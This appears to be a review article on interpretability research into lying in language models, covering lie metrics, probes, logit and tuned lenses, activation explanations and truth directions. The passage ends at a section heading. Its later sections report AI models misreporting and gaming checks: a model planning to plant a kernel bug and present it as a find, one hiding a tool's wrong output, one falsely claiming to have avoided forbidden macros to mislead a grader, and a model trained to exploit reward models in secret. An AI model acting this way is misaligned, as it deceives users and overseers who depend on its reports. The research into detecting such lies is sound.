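# What interpretability methods show about lying in language models: logit lens, causal interventions and activation steering

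## What counts as a lie, and how a transformer produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it, one fragment at a time. A competent chat model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. If the prompt first tells it to lie, the same model answers "Sydney" or "Melbourne". Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same in both cases, so a missing fact cannot explain the wrong answer. Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers who apply it to lying want to know where in the network the right answer is present, what turns it into a wrong one, and whether an observer could detect or reverse the change.

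The Canberra example comes from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), which mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Anyone can download the model's weights and inspect every number it computes. Most of the evidence on lying comes from open-weight models like this one.

### Lies, mistakes and honesty

Many false answers are not lies. A model that lies has the right answer available, but a model that never learned Australia's capital might also answer "Sydney", a plausible guess because the city is famous. Researchers call this a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a student guessing in a hard exam, because the model produces a plausible answer instead of indicating its uncertainty.

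Philosophers define lying more strictly. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, so he is lying by this definition, even though the comrade happens to be there.

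Work on language models usually keeps the condition about belief and drops the one about intention. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes and believes to be false, whatever the purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying in nearly the same way. In the Canberra example, the user asked the model to lie, so its false answer misled nobody. On the traditional definition it is doubtful that the model lied, but on the weaker one it did. In this weaker sense, a model lies when it makes a statement that it represents as false, which is about as much as most experiments can test.

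Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They point out that knowingly saying something false is a much broader category. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a "lie" without referring to the speaker's beliefs, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, on the grounds that nobody could say what beliefs, if any, a system like GPT-3 had.

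*Truthful AI* also separates two words that people often run together. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. A system that believes only what is true is "undeluded". For every statement S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it says only what it believes and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone is not enough. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is honest but wrong. *Truthful AI* points out that if training rewards both honesty and some false statement, a model can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the statement.

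Truthfulness tests tend to reward knowledge, which can increase while honesty declines. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models in *The MASK Benchmark* and found that factual accuracy rose with the computing power used for training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

Accuracy on true/false questions can show that a model knew answers it did not give. A model that knows nothing gets about half of such questions right, but in *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023), the best lying prompts pushed the accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat, a larger and older Meta model, below 5%. To be wrong that reliably, a model must first estimate whether the statement is true and then give the opposite answer. For open questions, the usual check is to ask without pressure first. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly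 under a neutral prompt. This check assumes that the model still holds the same belief when told to lie, but a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says.

### Measuring how often a model lies

Huan and colleagues turn the difference between lying and hallucinating into two numbers. P(truth) is the probability that the model gives to all correct answers combined, averaged over a set of questions. Then:

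- P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)
- P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

"Lying intent" means that the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. Suppose a model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 when asked plainly for Australia's capital and 0.04 when told to lie. Its P(hallucination) is 0.05 and its P(lying) is 0.96. Neither number alone shows whether the model is lying, because a model that had learned nothing about Canberra would score high on both.

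The measure can overstate lying because it counts every reply except the right answer as a lie. A model told to lie may refuse, or it may print nonsense because an experimenter has switched off part of the network, and both replies count as lies. If 100 questions about capital cities draw 60 false answers, 25 refusals, 5 strings of gibberish and 10 correct answers, P(lying) is 0.90, although the model lied 60 times.

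Huan and colleagues acknowledge this, and for some experiments that disable parts of the network they use a ten-point "liar score" assigned by a second language model. A convincing lie gets 9, a weaker one 6, gibberish 3 and a correct answer 0. This score has its own distortion, because an intervention that reduced a model to pure gibberish would lower it from 9 to 3, which on a graph looks like two thirds of the way to honesty. The paper's appendix even labels scores of 1 to 3 as "truth". A falling liar score is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless someone also reads the replies, which Huan and colleagues say they generally did.

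Ren and colleagues address the problem by sorting replies into more categories. Each item in MASK has a proposition with a known answer, a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions that elicit the model's belief. They ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A judge model extracts the assertion and the belief, and a program compares them and counts a mismatch as a lie. Evasions under pressure, and cases where the neutral answers show no consistent belief, go into a separate category.

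Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items, and no model in the comparison was openly honest on more than 46%, so at least 27% of Claude's answers were neither lies nor openly honest. The headline honesty score, 1 − P(lie), counts all of these as honest, which makes it a more lenient measure than P(lying). The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 86.4% of 150 hand-labelled items.

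### Four ways to obtain a false statement

Models rarely deceive spontaneously, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, so researchers have to elicit lies in order to study them. The most direct way is to ask for one, as in "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Such instructed lies are easy to produce and label, and researchers can compare the prompt with a nearly identical one that asks for an honest answer.

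A researcher can also give the model an incentive to lie without mentioning lying. Huan and colleagues told a model to act as a salesperson whose product had known faults. The pressure prompts in MASK are similar, and include press statements and grant proposals in which the truth is inconvenient. Here the model has to infer that a falsehood would serve the goal, or at least behave as if it had.

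A model may also give a false answer because it agrees with a user's mistake. For example, a user asking for Australia's capital adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney", and a model that would otherwise have answered "Canberra" agrees. This is called sycophantic agreement. Whether it is also a lie depends on whether the model still represents Canberra as the capital or now represents Sydney as the capital.

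Finally, researchers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on chosen examples, until it gives the false answer without any instruction. The result is a trained lie, and a model deliberately given a known fault like this is called a model organism. Cooney and colleagues trained one to treat its user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. It uses feminine endings when the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when the user asks about their gender directly.

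These false answers may not all come from the same mechanism. A model instructed to lie has to pick up the word "lie" from the prompt and connect it with the question. Smith and colleagues discuss a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, which may not need to do this. It may have learned to respond to the name automatically with a wrong answer, or it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right, in which case its false answer is a sincere error.

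Prompts that give a model an incentive to lie raise a different doubt, because the model may treat the whole scene as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which it plays an agent guarding a secret facility and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini replied with a false assurance and described its own posture and steady voice. The reply reads like fiction, so it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. In another test, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed.

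Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies would be lies by any outside standard, but the entries would have nothing in common for a detector to find. Real networks are not lookup tables, but a chess program can raise the same problem. It may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line for another, without containing any part that represents "discovered attack", because each such move comes from a general search. Smith and colleagues still expect by default that the simpler kinds of deception in language models run on separate, purpose-built mechanisms. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors of prompted lies did much worse on trained ones, while Hollinsworth and colleagues later built detectors that worked in the same setting.

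### From tokens to an answer

The networks in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model that is built on Meta's Llama design and has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

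Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed the picture of this process that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and a layer never overwrites it. The layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h(l) is the stream at one position after layer l, then

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

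where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and m(l) the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer. In the usual arrangement the attention block adds its output first, and the MLP works from the updated stream. Follow the equation down to the bottom and the final vector is just the token's starting vector plus everything that any layer has added on the way.

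The attention block consists of attention heads, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to 1, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on "Australia" will mostly carry over information about Australia. The MLP processes each position independently, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. So if the word "lie" at the start of a prompt affects the answer at the end, some attention head must have carried the information across.

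After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by its output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 2 for "Melbourne", their probabilities would be 84%, 11% and 4%. If one component of the model lowered the logit for "Canberra" by 4, the probability of "Canberra" would drop to 9% and that of "Sydney" would rise to 67%.

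Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the final logits into a separate contribution from every head and every MLP, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The split covers only direct contributions. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, by writing something to the stream that a later component reads.

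Chat software wraps the user's message in a template, which puts several fixed tokens between the message and the model's reply. In Llama's case, these are a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant" and a marker that closes the header. Huan and colleagues call these template tokens "dummy tokens". Although they are the same whatever the user asks, each has its own residual stream that passes through every layer, and its attention heads can draw on both the question and the instruction to lie because both come earlier in the prompt. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last template token, the only position with access to the entire prompt.

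The residual stream at one position is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector v with as many numbers as the stream. To measure how far an activation (the values the network computes for a given input) lies along v, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. In two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) scores 2.0 and one of (−1, −2) scores −2.2. If true statements tend to score high on v and false ones low, v is a candidate for a truth direction.

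Elhage and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. The individual entries of the stream therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for directions instead. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) observes that because all layers share the one stream, a researcher can find a direction at one layer and examine it across the others. The direction may not mean the same thing at every layer.

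### Scoring a lie detector

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as true or false. The most common type, the linear probe, learns a direction and an offset. It takes the dot product of an activation with the direction, adds the offset, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. With the v above and an offset of zero, the two activations' probabilities of being true are 0.88 and 0.10.

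Probes and other detectors need scoring, and plain accuracy misleads when lies are rare. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. A detector that calls everything honest is right 90% of the time and useless. These are the measures that the studies report instead:

- **Balanced accuracy** averages the success rate on lies and the success rate on honest answers. The useless detector gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, and one that catches 80 of the 100 lies and clears 810 of the 900 honest answers gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%.
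- **False positive rate** is the share of honest answers that the detector flags as lies. In the case just given it is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The share of lies caught, 80%, is the recall or true positive rate.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie wins in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5.

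AUROC does not depend on a cut-off between "lie" and "honest", but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one. A probe can rank answers very well and still have poor balanced accuracy, because a cut-off chosen on one set of prompts can be wrong for another. False alarms can also outnumber lies when lies are rare. If 1,000 of a million answers are lies, a false positive rate of 1% produces 9,990 false alarms, about ten for every lie.

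### Information a model contains and information it uses

Suppose a probe decodes "Canberra is the capital" from the middle layers of a model that is about to output "Sydney". This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to build the lie or for anything else. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it, so a probe may be reading information that no later component uses. The probe is also a classifier itself, so it can rely on anything that correlates with its labels, including the presence of the word "lie" in half of the prompts.

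To find out what a model uses to produce its answer, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. They can delete a component's output (ablation), replace an activation with one from another run (activation patching), or add a vector to the residual stream (steering). Campbell and colleagues combined probing with patching. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes trained under an honest prompt could still tell true statements from false ones when the model was told to lie, so its activations still carried information about whether a statement was true. They then copied activations from honest runs into lying runs, and in one group of layers this changed most of the answers from wrong to right. When they repeated the patching in those layers but left out one attention head at a time, most heads made no difference.

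Intervention results can also be misread. If the model stops saying "Sydney" after an experimenter removes a component, the answer depended on that component in some way, but the component may have had no special connection with lying. The damaged model may go back to "Canberra" simply because it can no longer follow the instruction it was given, in which case it might also fail to follow a request to answer in French.

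## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens

A transformer normally converts a vector into a word prediction after its last layer. Because the residual stream vector has the same length after every layer, a researcher can apply that final step at any layer and see which word it predicts. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and named the method the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In research on lying, its obvious use is to check whether "Canberra" ranks above "Sydney" in the middle layers of a model that goes on to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital.

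### How the lens works

Let h(l) be the residual stream after layer l, W_U the output matrix and Norm the model's final layer normalisation. The lens gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output, and at any earlier layer it gives what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

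In a simplified example without normalisation, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens. The output vector for "Canberra" is (1, 0) and the one for "Sydney" is (0, 1). After a middle layer the stream is (2, 1), so the logits are 2 and 1, and the lens gives Canberra a probability of 73%. A later layer adds (−1, 2), which changes the stream to (1, 3) and gives Sydney 88%. The output shows only the wrong answer, Sydney, but the lens also shows that Canberra was ahead earlier and which layer reversed the order.

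In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the readings usually improved with depth. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the readings often included a good guess, which the upper layers refined. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess for the rest of the word was "oreceptor", and later layers converged on "oregressive".

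The logit lens isn't guaranteed to give a readable result, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers. The output matrix would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. According to nostalgebraist, two things make this less likely. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless changing them lowers the training loss. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

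### Why early layers can mislead

In some models the coordinates do change, and the plain lens fails. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of EleutherAI's open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the last token the model had read.

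The lens can also favour some words regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large amount of text and compared them with the model's average final predictions. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It is 1.2 bits between the two steps of the Canberra example. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the small model Pythia 160M differs from the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits.

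A lens that favours the names of famous cities could show "Sydney" at a middle layer whether or not the model is about to lie. A reading from a lying prompt therefore means little without a reading from the same layer under an honest prompt for comparison.

Belrose and colleagues trace the trouble to two causes. The layers that the lens skips do not add zero on average, so leaving them out removes a constant that the model relies on. The way the stream encodes information also drifts from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

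TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix A(l) translates layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix and vector for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible, leaving the model unchanged. The trained lens was much less biased than the plain lens and predicted text better in every model they tried. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. In principle, researchers could therefore use one lens to compare a model before and after it is trained to lie.

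The drawback of this training target is that the lens will tend to show the final output even at earlier layers. If a state like (2, 1) in the toy example nearly always ended in "Sydney", a well-trained lens would show "Sydney" at the middle layer and hide the lead for "Canberra". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the tuned lens as skipping ahead to the output on prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step. The researchers found it less useful than the plain lens for inspecting such steps, which are the part of interest in a lie.

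### Right answers that later layers override

Real models behave like the toy example when they copy mistakes from their prompts. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested language models on classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt. In some prompts, every example had a wrong label, and the errors were consistent. In a toy dataset, for instance, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" might all be labelled "sport" before the model had to label "beet". GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labelled examples than with correctly labelled ones.

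Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer. Through the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones, so stopping the model early made it more accurate when the examples were wrong. They call this "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models they tested.

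They also removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 by setting their outputs to zero. These are the average accuracies over 14 datasets:

| Version of GPT-J | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All late layers removed | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only late attention heads removed | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Only late MLPs removed | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing the late attention heads had almost the same effect as removing the whole late layers, so the heads cause most of the damage. This makes sense, because only attention can copy a label from an earlier example.

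Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They scored every head on how strongly it attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. For "beet", a high-scoring head would attend to the "sport" labels that followed the other vegetables. They call high-scoring heads "false induction heads", after the induction heads that other researchers had found, which continue repeated patterns in text. Removing the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads made little difference. They selected the five heads using only the toy dataset, but the effect carried over to the other 14 datasets.

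The lens also works on the output of a single head. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the model knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one. The evidence only partly supports this. Removing the late layers recovered about 10 of the 28 points lost, so for many items the middle layers did not favour the right answer either. Nobody told these models to lie, and a model could treat forty consistent labels as defining a new labelling scheme, which would make "sport" the correct answer for "beet".

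They tested a version of that objection on a dataset of film reviews by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no natural connection to the reviews. If the model were only learning a new scheme, the words used as labels should not matter. But the early layers beat chance with the original labels and not with the letters. At least in this dataset, then, the middle layers carried the ordinary meaning of the labels, which the later layers overrode.

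### Entropy in lies and true answers

Models explicitly instructed to lie provide a more direct test. *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (Dombrowski and Corlouer, 2024) starts from research on people, who usually need more effort and time to lie than to tell the truth. A transformer performs the same number of operations for every token, so timing cannot reveal a lie. Dombrowski and Corlouer instead examined how the lens's predictions change from layer to layer.

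One of their measures is entropy, which captures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one split evenly between eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the toy example, the entropy is 0.84 bits when Canberra has 73% of the probability and 0.53 bits when Sydney has 88%.

Dombrowski and Corlouer gave a model unfinished statements with an instruction either to tell the truth or to lie. They kept only the statements that the model completed truthfully under the first instruction and falsely under the second. They then applied the lens at the last token before the completion, such as the "is" before "Paris" or "Rome".

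In Zephyr-7B-beta, the main model in the study, true answers formed in earlier layers than false ones. The probability of the token the model eventually chose rose earlier and reached a higher level, and entropy was lower from the middle layers onwards. The KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one started higher for true answers but fell sooner and faster. Results were similar with two Llama chat models, the tuned lens and differently worded instructions. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) later turned the layer-by-layer entropy curve into a general method for comparing how models reach their predictions.

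The higher entropy may come mostly from the number of possible false answers rather than from deception, an explanation Dombrowski and Corlouer raise themselves. Australia has one capital but many other cities, so there are more ways to answer falsely. One control would be to ask the model to name any Australian city, which would probably also raise the entropy even though the answer is honest. Another would be to use statements with only two possible answers, so that there is just one false answer and one true one.

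The effect also varied with the questions. *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, Dombrowski and Corlouer's online summary, reports a larger difference on a dataset about cities and a much smaller one on statements adapted from a trivia collection. The model completed the trivia statements truthfully much less often, so it was probably less sure of the answers. A detector based on entropy might therefore confuse lying with uncertainty. Dombrowski and Corlouer call the study exploratory, and they used descriptive statistics without significance tests.

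### From "Canberra" to "Melbourne"

Huan and colleagues applied the lens to every token near the end of a prompt, whereas Dombrowski and Corlouer used only one position. Their prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct asked for a one-word answer, told the model to lie or deceive the user, and then asked for the capital of Australia. For each position and layer, they recorded the top token and the entropy.

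At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra", with a low entropy of about 2. Attention heads could already have brought information to this position from the instruction to lie, but the lens still showed the true answer. At the last layer, the prediction switched to the marker that ends the user's turn. This switch is unrelated to lying, because a language model predicts the next token at every position, and in a chat template that marker always follows the question.

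The false answers appeared at the template tokens. At the marker that opens the header, the top prediction in the late layers was "New York", "Sydney" or "Perth", and the entropy was about 6. The top prediction changed again at the last layer, this time to "assistant", the next word in the template. At the final template token, where the model computes the first word of its reply, the prediction was "Melbourne".

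Huan and colleagues describe the candidate answers at the template tokens as a rehearsal of the lie, but the high entropy suggests that the model favored these candidates only weakly. An even choice between three cities would have an entropy of only 1.6 bits, so most of the probability must have been on other tokens. A chart of top tokens doesn't show this, because it prints only the most likely token at each layer, however small its lead.

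Huan and colleagues report in their appendix that the same rehearsal occurs when the model tells the truth. Candidate answers appear in the late layers before the reply begins, and the last layer switches to the next template token. An early answer in the template is therefore not a sign of a lie. However, false candidates appear at the template tokens only when the prompt asks for a lie. The researchers therefore looked more closely at those positions and switched off components there to test whether the lie depended on them.

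The sequence suggests that the model retrieves "Canberra" first and then uses the template tokens to find a replacement, but the lens alone cannot confirm this. Attention heads at later positions can read "Canberra" from the stream at the question mark before the last layer replaces it, but the lens does not show whether they do. Huan and colleagues report similar patterns with other prompts and questions, but they show only individual charts and do not count how often the patterns occur.

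The choice of lens probably matters here too. At the question mark, the model's final output is the end-of-turn marker. A tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it might show that marker in the late layers where the plain lens shows "Canberra".

### Information that is not yet a word

Halawi and colleagues point out that a successful lens reading is stronger evidence than a successful probe. A probe can extract a correct label from almost any direction in a large vector, whereas the lens shows an answer only if it lies along the direction the model uses for output. A failed reading is therefore weak evidence that the answer is absent, since the residual stream can hold a lot of information that the lens doesn't show.

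Suppose the toy example has a third dimension that records whether the prompt contains an instruction to lie, and the output vectors become (1, 0, 0) for "Canberra" and (0, 1, 0) for "Sydney". The stream is (2, 1, 5) with the instruction and (2, 1, 0) without it. The lens gives Canberra 73% in both cases, because neither output vector uses the third number. But a later layer can still read that number and add (−1, 2, 0) only when it is large, which makes Sydney the more likely answer.

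In an early real case, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which the phrase "when people say plasma" was about to occur a second time. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the last few layers. Before then, the model must have carried some information about the word in a form the lens did not decode as "plasma". In studies of sycophantic agreement, the lens can likewise miss the signal that carries a user's mistaken opinion.

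Anthropic's 2026 paper addresses part of the problem with what it calls the Jacobian lens, which inserts a matrix before the usual calculation:

softmax(W_U · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

In the Jacobian lens, J(l) estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer l affects the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The plain logit lens is the special case where J(l) is the identity matrix. Because J(l) includes later positions, the Jacobian lens shows words the model is inclined to produce at some point, not necessarily next.

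The researchers compared the two lenses on a model that a separate team had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to hide this. At the start of the reply, the Jacobian lens placed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 tokens, even on ordinary prompts such as a multiplication problem. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. The Jacobian lens also showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden objective.

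*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also covers false statements that nobody had requested. In one internal session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed the word "fake" while the model was writing "add", before it had written any word related to deception.

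These readings can mislead. In another session, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong value with the right one and did not tell the user. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attributed the word to a system prompt that described tool calls as private, not to a decision to conceal the error. The method also detects only concepts that have a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

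### Explanations in ordinary language

A list of single words cannot distinguish "the user is hiding something" from "hide this from the user". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, addresses this by training a language model to describe activations in full sentences. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, writes a short text about an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

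The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The verbalizer thus first learned to describe activations from another model's guesses about them. This stage brought it to about half of its final score.

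In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had given a different number. The answer was correct, but the reply left the user with a false impression of the tool's output.

According to the explanations, the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and returned to that number in its reply. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had detected the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked the claim about the early calculation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the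 problem, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The graphs support that claim, but they do not settle whether the model intended to conceal anything.

A second case is closer to an unrequested lie. During a training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code. It used one anyway and added a line at the top of its script stating that it had not. Its visible output did not comment on this. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

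Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a simpler situation to test whether such explanations correspond to anything that affects behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the explanations did mention it. The researchers then edited an explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector of the same kind did, and the model still replied with numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

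They also considered whether the two copies had developed a private code, in which the text means something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French should break such a code, but these changes reduced the reconstruction score only slightly.

The verbalizer's most serious known fault is that it often makes false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. For a passage about Korean royal records, for instance, it named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and test the important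 ones with other methods.

They could measure these error rates because they could check claims about a passage against its text. There is no such text for checking a claim that a model meant to mislead its grader. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may also infer a motive that the activation does not contain.

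## Linear directions for truth and for deception

The logit lens shows only information that lies along the directions a model uses for output. A probe can find other directions if researchers have labelled examples to train it on. Several groups have used probes to look for a truth direction. The direction they find depends on how they calculate it and on which statements they use.

### Three ways to find a direction

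The simplest method is to average the activations for true statements, average those for false statements, and subtract. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the true statements mention famous cities more often than the false ones, the direction will partly encode fame.

Logistic regression searches for the direction and offset that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that it can classify better than the difference of means, the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, and still miss the truth direction. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to an activation and falsehood adds (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as formality, adds c × (1, 1), with c spread evenly between −2 and 2 across statements. The difference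 of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But it misclassifies some statements, because a true statement with c = −2 lies at (−1, −2) and gets a negative score.

Logistic regression will find the direction (1, −1), because every true statement scores 1 along it and every false one −1, whatever its formality. The classifier labels every statement correctly, but its direction is 45 degrees away from the truth direction. We can move a false statement's score from −1 to 1 by adding (1, −1), which equals (2, 0) − (1, 1). This edit makes the statement true and lowers its formality.

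Marks and Tegmark therefore keep the difference of means as the direction. When they classify new statements from the same dataset, they multiply it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which corrects for overlapping features. They call this mass-mean probing.

A third method uses pairs of prompts, such as the same question with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie. The researcher subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, which removes whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic. The researcher then takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the line along which they vary most. This line may not match what the differences have in common. If four differences are (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 3) and (2, −3), their average is (2, 0), but the squares add up to 16 along the first axis and 36 along the second. The first principal component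 is therefore (0, 1), which has no consistent relation to the instruction. Principal component analysis also usually requires subtracting the average difference first, which removes the shared part.

None of the three methods can correct for a badly chosen dataset, such as one in which only the lying prompts contain the word "lie".

### Transfer between datasets in LLaMA-2

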